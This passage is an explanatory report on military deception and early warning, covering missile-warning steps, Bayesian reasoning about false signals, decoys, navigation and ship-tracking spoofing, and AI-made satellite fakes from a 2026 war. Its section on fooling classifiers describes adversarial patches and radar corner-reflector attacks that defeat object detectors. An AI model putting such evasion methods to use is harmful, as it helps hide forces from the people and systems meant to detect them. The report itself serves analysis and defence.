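# Deception and Ambiguity in AI-Assisted Intelligence and Early Warning

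## What is a warning system, and what does a deceiver try to change?

A warning system consists of the sensors, analysts and procedures a government uses to try to learn of an attack in time to do something about it. Satellites and radars watch for missile launches day and night, and analysts read intercepted messages, satellite photographs and reports from spies to try to work out what a foreign leadership has decided. Nobody can observe an intention, so analysts reason from signals, which are observations that bear on what an adversary is doing or intends. The adversary produces most of those signals and can change many of them, and military deception is the deliberate use of that power. In recent years intelligence agencies have also given some of the work to machine-learning software, which finds objects in images, combines sources and drafts text, so a deceiver may now have to fool a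 program as well as a person.

### How a signal becomes a warning

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands American nuclear forces, set out the steps in a 2011 instruction on missile warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) quotes and explains the redacted text. STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction since 2011.

When a rocket lifts off from a distant test range, an infrared satellite picks up the heat of its exhaust. In the first step, detection, the sensor system or its operator has to identify the heat as a launch against a background of aurora, sun glare, interference and satellites already in orbit. In the second step, discrimination, software and crews use the rocket's heading and location to work out whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies, or is a harmless test. In the last step, notification, the result goes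 to command centres by data link or voice. Before officers treat the event as a nuclear attack, they look for confirmation from a physically different kind of sensor, normally a ground radar. They call this rule dual phenomenology.

A signal can be lost at any of these steps. At 7:02 on the morning of 7 December 1941, Army radar on the Hawaiian island of Oahu detected a group of approaching aircraft. The two privates operating the radar telephoned Fort Shafter, where the duty officer took the aircraft for American B-17 bombers due from the mainland and told the men to disregard them. Detection worked, but discrimination failed, so the commanders at Pearl Harbor were not told about the aircraft. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, adds that the officer did not radio the aircraft to check.

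That was a miss, a failure to warn of an attack that is happening. The opposite error is a false alarm, a warning of an attack that is not happening. STRATCOM uses narrower terms. It calls it a "false report" when an operator releases a report of a missile event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release, and a "mission failure" when an operator fails to release a report of an event that did meet them. Operators can make one error less likely by adjusting how readily the system reports, but this makes the other more likely. STRATCOM concedes that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

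The command sets that balance differently for different users. Commanders of troops in the field have so little time to react to a short-range missile that they want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. Warning of a nuclear attack on the United States goes to a president who might respond with nuclear weapons, and for that warning STRATCOM demands reports that are unambiguous as well as quick.

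Specialists also divide warning by when it arrives. Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun, usually from sensors such as satellites and radars. Strategic warning is notice, usually from intelligence, that an attack may be coming in anywhere from minutes to months. STRATCOM defines "strategic warning" as notice that hostilities may be imminent, which loosely fits the ordinary meaning, but it also uses "strategic" missile warning for sensor reports of missiles already in flight. Hayes notes that nuclear strategists normally have a longer horizon in mind, and one of the reviewers Hayes thanks complained that "imminent" covers both minutes and days of warning. Copple uses another convention, common among intelligence officers, in which tactical warning arrives in the last days before a war.

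Strategic warning involves a comparable chain of steps, though there is no exhaust plume to track. Copple takes the steps from the strategist Thomas Mahnken. An enemy acts, and intelligence services either collect some trace of the action or fail to. Analysts interpret the trace, rightly or wrongly. Decision-makers then choose whether to act on the interpretation, and if they act, they may still do the wrong thing.

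Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the warning chain worked in some countries and failed in others on the same evidence. American and British services warned their governments three months ahead. Russian units then moved en masse towards the border from the central and western military districts. On 19 February, days before the first bombardment, Russian forces set up field hospitals near the frontier. The United States predicted the timing correctly. The invasion surprised Germany and France because, according to Copple, they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. Even professionals disagree about what would settle such a question. Copple sat in on a US military planning session where the officers argued for more than 90 minutes over how to define "unambiguous warning" and ended further apart than they had begun.

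### Signals, noise and an adversary with a plan

The standard account of why warning fails comes from Roberta Wohlstetter, an American strategist at the RAND Corporation. Her book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) examines why the United States did not foresee the Japanese attack, given how much its services had intercepted. She concluded that they had too much material. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and her husband Albert, summarises this as a failure to pick out a few faint signals from a mass of noise, meaning information that had no bearing on the attack. The signals became obvious only afterwards, because in December 1941, Wohlstetter wrote, there was "a good deal of evidence available to support all the wrong interpretations".

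In a 1979 essay on the spread of nuclear weapons, reprinted by Zarate and Sokolski, the Wohlstetters later concluded that usable warning time starts, at best, when someone has reliably distinguished the signal from the noise. A satellite photograph that sits in a file for a month before anyone understands it gives no warning during that month. The essay also describes ambiguity that requires no lie. A plant that separates plutonium can serve a power programme or a bomb programme, and a government that has not decided between them, or does not want to announce its decision, benefits when outsiders cannot tell which one the plant is for.

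Nobody designs noise in the strict sense, and it is unrelated to what analysts are trying to find out. The aurora, for example, is no brighter when a missile is on its way. Analysts can therefore reduce noise with more observations and better filters. STRATCOM, for instance, gives its theatre warning coverage the top rating only where two infrared satellites view the same area from different angles. One effect is that a stray glint in one satellite's view is unlikely to appear in the other's.

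An adversary chooses its false signals to fit what it is hiding and what it believes the other side is looking for. If analysts collect more through a channel the adversary controls, they get more of the adversary's version. Filtering does not help much either, because a good false signal has the features that the filter lets through.

Pearl Harbor involved some deception as well as noise. Japan changed its radio call signs within days of the US Navy's war warning of 27 November. The carriers sailed in radio silence while stations on land kept up false traffic. The US naval intelligence officer Edward Layton did not see the missing carrier traffic as a danger sign and assumed the ships were still in home waters. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) reconstructed the case with a probability model and found that the silence carried considerable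 information, which the Americans misinterpreted.

### Two kinds of deception

Deception had little systematic theory until the late 1970s, when a group at the US Naval Postgraduate School began studying it with CIA funding. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, define it as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". They treat cover, lying and deception as nested concepts. Cover is the keeping of secrets. Lying includes cover and adds an effort to draw the target's attention to something false. Deception includes lying and adds the target's response, so a liar whom nobody believes has not deceived anyone. The deceiver wants to shape what the target believes, then what the target does, and finally to gain from it. Daniel and colleagues would measure success by that gain, and think historians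 are too generous when they credit a deception with success once the target believed it, as they often do.

They then separate two variants by their effect on the target. Ambiguity-increasing deception keeps several conclusions plausible, so the target cannot choose between them. An attacker's preparations usually become more revealing as the attack approaches, and analysts count on this. The deceiver tries to keep the target confused enough, for long enough, that the real operation never stands out. The false possibilities must be plausible, and dangerous enough that the target cannot ignore them. The target then tends to wait for more information or spread its forces thinly over every contingency, and both reactions help the attacker. Before the Allied landing in Sicily in 1943, the British, under Plan Barclay, threatened landings elsewhere in the Mediterranean and twice pretended to postpone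 them. German officers later testified to confusion about both the place and the date.

Misleading deception removes ambiguity by making one wrong conclusion look convincing, so that the target commits itself to the wrong contingency. In 1941 Germany could not hide the army it was massing on the Soviet border, so it made the build-up look like an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. Stalin also expected Hitler to issue an ultimatum before any attack, and the Germans built on that expectation. The historian Barton Whaley, whom Daniel and colleagues quote, judged that the ploy left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

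In practice, misleading an enemy and confusing him overlap. A deceiver may intend to mislead but only confuse, because a prudent commander seldom relies entirely on one forecast. Daniel and colleagues therefore place outcomes on a continuum from convinced error to complete confusion. They put Fortitude South, the Allied effort to make the Germans expect the main 1944 landing at Calais, perhaps three-quarters of the way towards convinced error, because Hitler's generals concentrated at Calais but kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. The Federation of American Scientists' *Military Deception* describes a US Army manual that still divides deception into a form that raises the enemy's uncertainty, to delay or paralyse a decision, and a form that lowers it, to prompt a mistaken one.

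### What deception does to the evidence

Bayes' rule, the basic formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the difference exact. Suppose analysts are weighing two hypotheses about a neighbouring state: it is preparing an attack, or it is holding an exercise. In its odds form the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the signal arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if an attack is coming, divided by its probability if there is only an exercise. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of an attack, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

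In an example with invented figures, the analysts start with a 10 per cent chance of attack, or odds of 1 to 9. The neighbour then keeps its reservists with their units when the exercise is due to end. From experience, the analysts expect to see this in 80 per cent of cases before an attack and in 10 per cent of cases after an ordinary exercise, a ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 9, which raises the probability of attack to about 47 per cent.

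A second signal multiplies the odds again if it is independent of the first, given each hypothesis. Another ratio of 8 would raise the probability to about 88 per cent. But if the second report just repeats the first by another route, the probability should stay at 47 per cent. Any sound model of the warning decision has to separate independent signals from correlated ones, as *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* does. Many analysts use a rougher, related method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they score each piece of evidence against every hypothesis and favour the one with the least evidence against it.

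If the neighbour spends several years also keeping its reservists under arms after 80 per cent of exercises, the ratio becomes 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and the estimate stays at 10 per cent however clearly the analysts see the reservists. Ambiguity-increasing deception has made the signal uninformative, though the analysts have made no error. From the late 1960s, Egypt held yearly exercises by the Suez Canal that depicted an invasion of Israel. Copple recounts that Israeli analysts came to expect a surge of troops there every year.

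Misleading deception works only if analysts still trust the old figures. A neighbour that is about to attack might announce that its reservists are going home. On the old figures, such announcements come before 20 per cent of attacks and after 90 per cent of exercises, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. The analysts would then lower their estimate of an attack from 10 per cent to about 2.4 per cent in the last days before the war. Egypt did something similar on 4 October 1973, when it publicly announced that it had released 20,000 reservists. Israel had counted on 48 hours' notice to mobilise, but it ordered a partial call-up only on the morning of 6 October, the day the war began.

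Suppose the analysts now assume that an attacker would always stage such an announcement. The ratio becomes 1.0 / 0.9, about 1.1, and the estimate moves to 11 per cent. They no longer draw the false conclusion, but the announcement is now weak evidence either way. Suspicion moves a misleading ratio back towards 1, and usually not far past it, which matches the drift from misleading to ambiguity-increasing deception that Daniel and colleagues saw in the historical cases. Suspicion also limits the deceiver somewhat, because if analysts know that a reassuring sign appears more often before attacks than after exercises, they have reason to worry when they see it.

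The analyst must still decide whether to raise the alarm or wait, and that decision depends on the consequences of an attack as well as its probability. Blum and Paté-Cornell found that the probabilities of the various possible Japanese attacks in 1941 were fairly low, but that the consequences were grave enough for such estimates to have been useful to commanders. A deceiver therefore only has to keep the estimated probability below the level at which the other side would act.

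### Where machines now work

Software now has a role at every step of the chain, but that role varies widely and is most established in detection. *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (Bredenkamp, 2026), given to a House subcommittee in April, lists early warning among the duties of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency wants models that match or beat people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Its ASPEN programme supplies imagery intelligence for warning and is meant to handle a near tripling of the data that reaches analysts.

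Maven, the best known of these systems, began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported that it had over 20,000 active users across more than 35 military software tools, four times as many users as in March 2024. The growth strained the system. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in August 2024 that Maven had slowed down because its computing capacity had not changed since 2017, though ExecutiveGov (2025) later reported that the agency had bought enough capacity to keep up. Much of this use is for targeting, which is a different job from judging whether a government means to go to war. Army leaders hope Maven will help a unit choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour.

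The evidence for that second job is thinner. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) interviewed officials, academics and companies in Britain and the United States for *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, and found that people still did most strategic warning, using AI tools for particular tasks. Some commercial platforms fuse text or satellite imagery to monitor events as they happen, and others make forecasts. The company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the US military's Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. But as of April 2025, the researchers had found no system that could forecast geopolitical flashpoints consistently and accurately. Models have improved a great deal since, but the two obstacles the researchers named are less likely to have gone away, because neither is mainly a shortage of computing power. Wars are rare and the records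 of them are inconsistent, so a model has few cases from which to learn how often a given signal precedes an attack. The outcome can also depend on the decisions of a few individuals, some of whom intend to deceive.

AI is now also used for notification. NGA labels products made by AI "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), and Breaking Defense reported that Whitworth told a conference "no human hands" take part in that template or its dissemination. Language models also summarise and draft text at this stage. Balakrishnan and colleagues point to American agencies' adoption of generative AI and to REASON, a government research programme for software that comments on an analyst's draft and suggests further evidence.

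How much any of this helps against a deceiver depends on whether the signal still has a useful likelihood ratio. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan 2026), written by a former CIA case officer for the agency's own journal, gives an example. People in every city drop paper cups on the ground every day, and occasionally one of them is an intelligence officer leaving a memory card for an agent. If the officer sets the cup down carefully to keep the card from falling out, software monitoring street cameras may notice, because litterers do not do that. If the officer glues the card in and throws the cup like everyone else, Mulligan doubts that any surveillance system could tell the difference. A security service cannot investigate every piece of litter, but it can investigate litter dropped by people it already suspects, so Mulligan expects an officer's cover to matter more as surveillance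 improves.

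## How can objects and signals be made to support conflicting conclusions?

Mulligan's intelligence officer, who drops a paper cup exactly as a litterer would, exploits a limit that every sensor has. A camera records only a few properties of an object, such as its outline and brightness, and an analyst or a program must infer what the object is from those. If two different objects have the same recorded properties, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the picture gives even the best analyst no grounds for choosing between them. Most physical deception is an attempt to create such a match, and how hard that is depends on what the sensor measures.

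### Camouflage and decoys

Camouflage makes a sensor's readings of an object match those of its surroundings. An ordinary camera measures reflected light, so a net in the colours of the ground can hide a truck from it. A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, which depends on temperature and surface material, so a warm engine under the same net may show up clearly at night. Imaging radar records the echoes of microwave pulses, which pass through cloud, smoke and ordinary cloth and reflect strongly off metal. Camouflage that works against one of these sensors therefore often does nothing against the others.

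*Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System* (Gronlund, 2000) describes an extreme case, in which a nuclear warhead is enclosed in a shroud cooled with liquid nitrogen. The shroud would give off so little infrared radiation that a heat-seeking interceptor could not detect the warhead in time to hit it. Ground radars would still track the warhead and could guide the interceptor near it, but not close enough for a hit.

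A decoy imitates a valuable object as sensors would measure it. Satellite pictures in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) show silhouettes of Tu-95 bombers painted on the tarmac at Engels-2, a Russian air base, beside a real Tu-95. From directly above, the painted and real aircraft have much the same outline. But paint has no height, so it casts no shadow, and it returns nothing like the radar echo of a metal fuselage. A decoy only has to match the measurements the other side will take, so its maker needs to know which sensors it will face.

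### Making the real object look like a decoy

Anti-simulation saves the cost of making decoys convincing. The owner keeps the decoys crude and disguises the real objects to look like them.

In an invented example, a country has 10 real missile launchers and sets out 40 decoys. A rival runs its satellite pictures through a classifier, a program that sorts objects into types, and analysts look at whatever it flags as a launcher. The classifier flags 9 of the real launchers (90 per cent) and 12 of the decoys (30 per cent). Of the 21 flagged objects, 43 per cent are real. That is a useful improvement on the 20 per cent the rival started with, but more than half of the objects the analysts look at are still decoys.

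The owner then covers the real launchers with the same sheeting as the decoys, and the classifier flags only half of them. It now misses five launchers instead of one. It still flags 12 decoys, so 5 of the 17 flagged objects, or 29 per cent, are real. The likelihood ratio of a flag has dropped from 3 (0.9 / 0.3) to about 1.7 (0.5 / 0.3).

| Case | Real launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of flags that are real | Real launchers missed |
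|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 decoys, no disguise | 9 | 12 | 43% | 1 |
| 40 decoys, partial disguise | 5 | 12 | 29% | 5 |
| 80 decoys, no disguise | 9 | 24 | 27% | 1 |
| 40 decoys, perfect disguise | 3 | 12 | 20% | 7 |
| 40 decoys, partial disguise, more sensitive classifier | 9 | 28 | 24% | 1 |

Doubling the number of decoys reduces the share of flagged objects that are real launchers about as much as the partial disguise does, but it doesn't make the classifier miss more launchers. With a perfect disguise, the flag is worthless because one in five flagged objects is a real launcher, the same proportion as in the whole field. The rival can make the classifier more sensitive and find nine launchers again, but if the classifier then also flags 28 decoys, analysts have 37 objects to check instead of the original 21. The launchers' owner has therefore worsened the rival's trade-off between misses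 and false alarms, which STRATCOM's operators also face.

### Warheads among balloons

Anti-simulation should work even better in space than on the ground. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a report by a panel of physicists and engineers, explains why. A long-range missile burns for three to five minutes, then its warhead coasts above the atmosphere for another 20 to 30. With no air to slow them, a balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path, along with the spent rocket stage and other debris.

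Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system deployed to protect the continental United States from such missiles, is designed to hit the warhead during this coasting phase. Radars measure the strength of each object's echo and how it varies. An infrared sensor on the interceptor measures each object's brightness and compares it with stored information about what the warhead should look like. The sensor detects the objects only as points of light for most of the last minute before impact, and can make out shapes in the last few seconds.

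Balloons of aluminised plastic can imitate a warhead's radar, infrared and visible appearance, and an attacker can also hide the warhead inside one. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists (an American advocacy group) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines that possibility. Gronlund, one of the eleven physicists and engineers on the study's panel, later summarised the work. In the study's example, one balloon containing a warhead is released among dozens of empty ones, each a slightly different shape. If the empty balloons were identical, any small peculiarity would give the warhead away. Because the shapes vary, the defence cannot identify the warhead by looking for an unusual balloon.

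The panel assumed that every part of the defence worked as well as physics allows. It then considered whether the planned sensors could use the balloons' radar reflections, movement, shape or temperature to find the warhead, and concluded that an attacker could make balloons so that none of these would reveal it. The defence would have to shoot at every balloon. According to the American Physical Society, it would fire four or five interceptors at each object it could not identify. It has 44 interceptors, enough for about ten objects.

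According to Gronlund, critics of the 2000 study did not publicly dispute its calculations but raised two objections. Some, including Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the American missile defence programme, argued that a new missile state could not test countermeasures well enough to trust them. Gronlund replied that ground tests would be enough, and that such states do not hold their missiles to high standards either, since the United States had declared a North Korean missile operational after one test flight. Other critics expected the defence to overcome the countermeasures eventually. Gronlund conceded that it might overcome some, but thought the attacker would have years of notice because American programmes are fairly open.

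I find no public evidence that would settle the first objection.

North Korea said in June 2024 that it had tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but South Korean video suggests that the test failed. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites secrecy as the reason there are few histories of what states have actually built. The physicists make a strong case, but only about what an attacker could do.

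American flight tests have not shown that interceptors can tell a warhead from a decoy that closely resembles it. Interceptors hit their targets in 11 of the 20 tests since 1999, but the decoys in those tests were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the difference into the interceptor beforehand. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) added that decoys which proved hard to distinguish in early tests did not appear in later ones. The Missile Defense Agency rejects the American Physical Society's overall verdict. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the agency answered the first edition of the society's report by citing recent successful tests and a favourable report from the Pentagon's own tester. In 2024 that tester said the system could stop a small number of missiles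 carrying simple countermeasures. Both sides could be right, because a warhead inside a balloon is not a simple countermeasure in this sense.

### False radio, navigation and ship-tracking signals

A radio intercept station measures the frequency, strength, timing and direction of a transmission. Analysts who cannot read a message's cipher may still infer the presence of a headquarters from the amount of traffic and from who answers whom. A few trucks with transmitters and a script can produce the same pattern as an army. The Allies did this in 1944 to support Fortitude South, simulating the radio traffic of a fictitious army group in south-east England.

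Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception: AI's Killer App?*, suggest that a military could also apply anti-simulation to signals by adding the telltale flaws of computer-generated fakes to its genuine radio traffic. Software that detects fakes would then reject real messages, or its operators would have to stop trusting it.

Satellite navigation receivers can also be made to report a false position. A receiver calculates its position by measuring when signals arrive from at least four satellites. Each signal carries the time it was sent and the satellite's position. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with imitations whose timing matches what a receiver would measure somewhere else. The receiver then calculates correctly from false signals and gets the wrong position. In June 2017, receivers on ships in the Black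 Sea placed the ships at an airport on land.

Encryption and digital signatures make satellite navigation signals much harder to imitate. Military signals use encryption, and Europe's Galileo system now lets civilian users check that a navigation message is genuine. Neither method fully prevents someone from recording a genuine signal and replaying it after a delay.

Ship tracking is easier to falsify because the receiving station does not measure the ship's position. Under the Automatic Identification System, a ship broadcasts its identity, position and course by radio, and the station decodes the message. A false position may come from a spoofed navigation receiver on board, a crew that enters false details, or someone elsewhere who made up the message.

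In June 2021, tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but webcams showed both ships still in port at Odesa. A few days later, HMS Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots. An analyst with only the tracking data would have seen one false approach and one real one in the same format. The webcams exposed the false tracks because they recorded light from the ships, which the forger did not control.

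### What Ukraine shows

The war in Ukraine has produced many examples of deception but few measurements of how well it worked. In August 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at Engels-2 with tyres laid across their wings and fuselages. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. The War Zone thought they were more likely meant to confuse missiles that compare the view ahead with a stored image of the target. Ukraine had recently acquired missiles with infrared imaging seekers.

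A year later The War Zone reported that the US military had confirmed this explanation, citing Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), supports a narrower claim. Moore called a plane with tyres on its wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising, but did not mention Russia in that passage. The remark is good evidence that a senior American official believed tyres could defeat such models, and weaker evidence of what Russian commanders intended. When the tyres first appeared, The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* called their effectiveness unknown, and Moore gave no figures for it.

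The War Zone judges that Ukraine has used physical decoys more than Russia has. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The officials had an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible because a drone operator looking for a launcher has little time to check what the camera shows.

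Sound can also be used to deceive. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines that played recordings of Ukrainian voices to suggest soldiers where there were none. Armed ground robots then attacked where the Russians did not expect an attack and took a section of trench. The Russians had never faced an all-robot assault before, so it is hard to say how much the voices contributed.

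### Patterns that fool a classifier

Tyres probably cause a computer-vision model to make mistakes because its training pictures contained few aircraft with tyres on them. An adversarial example is designed more deliberately. A detector is a neural network that gives each part of a picture a score for how likely it is to contain an object. Someone with a copy of the network can calculate how each small change to a pattern would raise or lower the score, and adjust the pattern until the score falls. The result may look like meaningless coloured blotches to a person.

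Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patterns of this kind against YOLOv3, an older but widely used detector, which they had trained to detect cars from above. One pattern was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof, and another was a set of three long strips on the ground around the car. When they inserted the patterns digitally into pictures, the strips worked best, cutting the detector's score by 86 per cent on average, compared with 73 per cent for the roof sheet.

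Printed patterns gave a different result in physical measurements that Woo and Lee credit to earlier work. These cover three cars, filmed in more than 7,000 frames from a building at about 40 metres and a drone at about 60 metres. In the footage from the building, the sheet on the car's roof reduced the average score to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level, while the strips reduced it to between 43 and 75 per cent. In the drone footage, the roof sheet reduced the score to between 21 and 75 per cent and was least effective in sunlight.

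Woo and Lee also tested random patterns, which worked surprisingly well. A random pattern digitally placed on the roof lowered the detector's accuracy from 56 to 20 on a standard 100-point scale, and the optimised pattern lowered it to 6. Covering the roof with almost anything therefore caused most of the drop in accuracy. Optimising the pattern mattered more for the detector's score, which the random pattern cut by only 29 per cent.

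These results do not carry over easily to intelligence work. Woo and Lee assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, which a foreign military would seldom have. In the sharpest commercial satellite pictures, a pixel covers about 30 centimetres, so the roof sheet would fill roughly four pixels by three and lose most of its pattern. The attack is more realistic against a low-flying drone. A person who looked at the picture would also see a car with a strange roof, but if software does the first search, the picture may never reach a person.

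People find radar images hard to read, so they are less likely to catch a radar classifier's mistakes. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack with corner reflectors, pieces of metal that send a strong echo back towards the radar. Earlier simulations had assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle. Lemeire and colleagues dropped that assumption, and four reflectors still made the classifier misidentify the target 69 per cent of the time, though this figure assumes full access to the classifier. They also noted that nobody had physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar system.

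### Does AI help hiders more than finders?

Geist and Blumenthal, researchers at RAND, argue that AI may favour the hider, although American officers have predicted for decades that better sensors would leave nowhere to hide. A finder has to combine incomplete and possibly false data from many sensors to locate many targets. The software relies on approximations and assumptions that a hider can exploit. The hider also knows its own forces thoroughly and can model how they will appear to a sensor.

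Geist and Blumenthal expect militaries to automate deception with "fog of war machines", which would plan how to combine decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment to confuse the other side as much as possible. The idea came partly from generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves in response to the other. The same approach could produce false sensor signatures as well as fabricated images. The output need not be convincing to cause confusion. Geist and Blumenthal cite a computer-generated picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object, and suggest that a military could make a battlefield just as baffling to people and machines.

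Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge that deception takes resources from fighting, and that it can be worse than useless if the enemy sees through it. But they give too little weight to what the hider does not know. To design a good deception, the hider needs to know which sensors and models the finder uses, and the finder has good reason to keep them secret. The hider also gets poor feedback, because an enemy that does not attack a decoy may have recognised it or never noticed it.

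Better software has already made simple decoys less useful, according to some of the people who would deploy them. In August 2024 General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, because an adversary's algorithms would "discount it immediately". He wanted decoys that also imitate an aircraft's signature and the daily activity around it. These features make each decoy more expensive, and decoys are attractive largely because they are cheap.

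Adding sensors also helps. Suppose the rival in the launcher example adds a radar that independently confirms 90 per cent of real launchers and only 10 per cent of decoys. If it checks the 17 objects that the classifier flagged after the disguise, it should confirm 4 or 5 real launchers and about one decoy, so almost four in five confirmed objects would be real. But this check can't find the five launchers that the classifier missed, because it covers only flagged objects. To find them, the rival has to search the whole area with the radar. And if the owner builds decoys that also have the right radar echo, much of the benefit disappears.

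A model can also be retrained to recognise a disguise once somebody notices it. Moore wanted analysts to label new pictures and retrain models themselves, because an adversary can replace the tyres with something else the day after a six-month update arrives. In 2024 Central Command chose tools from five companies for its staff to try without an engineer beside them. If retraining takes days, a disguise that works once may not work for long. Somebody still has to notice the disguise, which is easier at an air base that satellites photograph repeatedly than in a forest.

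Missile defence is the best case for the hider. The attacker can study the defence for years, while the defence may see the decoys only once and has less than half an hour to decide. Better sensors could still help. In 2012 the US National Academies recommended using high-resolution radars and infrared sensors together to watch the objects for longer, but the Pentagon chose smaller improvements. The atmosphere also strips away light decoys, but only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

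The evidence does not show that hiders generally have the advantage, although Geist and Blumenthal are right that AI will not make everything visible. The best-documented deceptions in Ukraine used paint, tyres, wood and loudspeakers, and none needed an automated planner. An opponent with several independent sensors and time to look again can expose many such deceptions.

Early warning may be harder than finding targets. An air force that wants to destroy launchers needs to know which ones are real, while a warning analyst mainly wants to know whether the real ones have left. Suppose there are 10 real launchers and 40 decoys. If the owner replaces each departing launcher with another decoy, the analyst will count 50 objects before and after, and knowing that 40 of them were always decoys will not help.

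## How are images, reports and training data falsified?

An army can add a false launcher to an analyst's count by building a decoy and placing it where a satellite may photograph it. Someone who can alter the photograph, or the report that describes it, does not need a decoy. Analysts and the software that helps them work from the same records, such as image files, captions, news articles, intercepted messages and computer logs. A falsifier can change a record at any point between the sensor and the reader.

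A government's exposure to fakes depends on where its records come from. The United States has its own reconnaissance satellites, and an outsider would have to break into a protected system to alter their images. Many other governments buy images from companies or get them from an ally, and all of them read the news. The best-documented recent fakes come from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Their makers mostly targeted the public, but the investigators who exposed the fakes published their methods, which intelligence agencies seldom do.

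### A radar in the wrong country

On the first day of the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had completely destroyed an American radar in Qatar that tracks ballistic missiles. The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, reported the statement without a picture. Within days it posted two satellite images that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after a drone strike. According to DW's *Fact check* (2026), that post drew over 950,000 views.

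*Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) identifies the site as the US Fifth Fleet's base in Manama, Bahrain, and reports that other posts placed the same pictures at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site retelling an article from The Economist, wrote that the newspaper that published the fake had claimed to show a base in Bahrain. But DW, Summers and the news agency AFP report that the claim was about Qatar, and DW quotes the caption.

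Fact-checkers exposed the fake by matching the "before" picture to a Google Earth image dated 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. Chopra (2026) adds in the AFP report *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that a row of cars stood in exactly the same places in the "after" picture, supposedly taken a year later, after an air attack. The "after" picture also had extra buildings at the top and bottom of the frame. Google's software found a watermark showing that Google's AI had made at least part of it.

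Iran had in fact attacked the base. Genuine satellite pictures show damage there, including to the white dome that appears in the fake, but the details differ. The Space Review identifies the destroyed equipment as satellite-communications terminals. The Guards' claim about Qatar also had some basis. On 3 March Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, exposed a different fake, in which the Qatar radar had a single octagonal antenna instead of its three round ones, and found no confirmation of a strike. ABC News (2026) later reported that experts had seen damage to that radar in satellite imagery from the same day.

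Iranian outlets had a motive to publish pictures of wrecked American equipment whether or not any missile had hit, so the fake had a likelihood ratio close to 1. An analyst who learned it was fake should therefore have returned to their estimate from before they saw it. Taking the forgery as proof that the base was unharmed would have been wrong.

A picture's stated source can also be false. SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* describes how someone used an AI program to turn a genuine black-and-white satellite image into a colour picture of a ship burning at an Iranian naval base. SpaceNews says that MizarVision, a Chinese imagery company, posted the picture. But DW reports that MizarVision had publicly disowned every account in its name on X, so an impostor may have posted it.

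### When the genuine pictures stop

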